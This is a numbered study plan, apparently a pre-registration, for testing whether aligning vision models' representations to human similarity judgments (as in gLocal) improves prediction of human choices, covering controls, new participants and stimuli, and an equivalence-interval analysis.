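1. Choose one main outcome and the smallest gain that would matter before collecting any data. Choice prediction should be the main outcome, with task accuracy reported separately. Testing three methods on two tasks at the 0.05 level gives about a one in four chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.
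2. Align at least 27 base models from many different families, which should be enough for bounds of ±0.02 in R² if the results vary as much as gLocal's did. Compare each one with its own base model and with a distillation control.
3. Add a version trained on deliberately wrong answers. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with gLocal, the transform either left the vectors unchanged or made performance on other tasks much worse, so the content of the answers clearly mattered there.
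4. Recruit new participants and use photographs that no alignment method has trained on. Include rules about broad categories and rules about pose or number, and take none of them from the THINGS embedding.
5. Fit both a linear learner and one based on distances, and report the results trial by trial. Train a probe on plenty of labelled examples of each rule to detect damaged features.
6. Include the SLIP networks trained with and without captions as a positive control.
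7. Treat networks, not individual comparisons, as the sample, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average gain over each baseline. An interval entirely above +0.02 would show a useful gain, and one entirely between −0.02 and +0.02 would show that the average effect is too small to matter. An interval that crosses either bound would leave the size of the effect unresolved, and the next step would be to test more networks.
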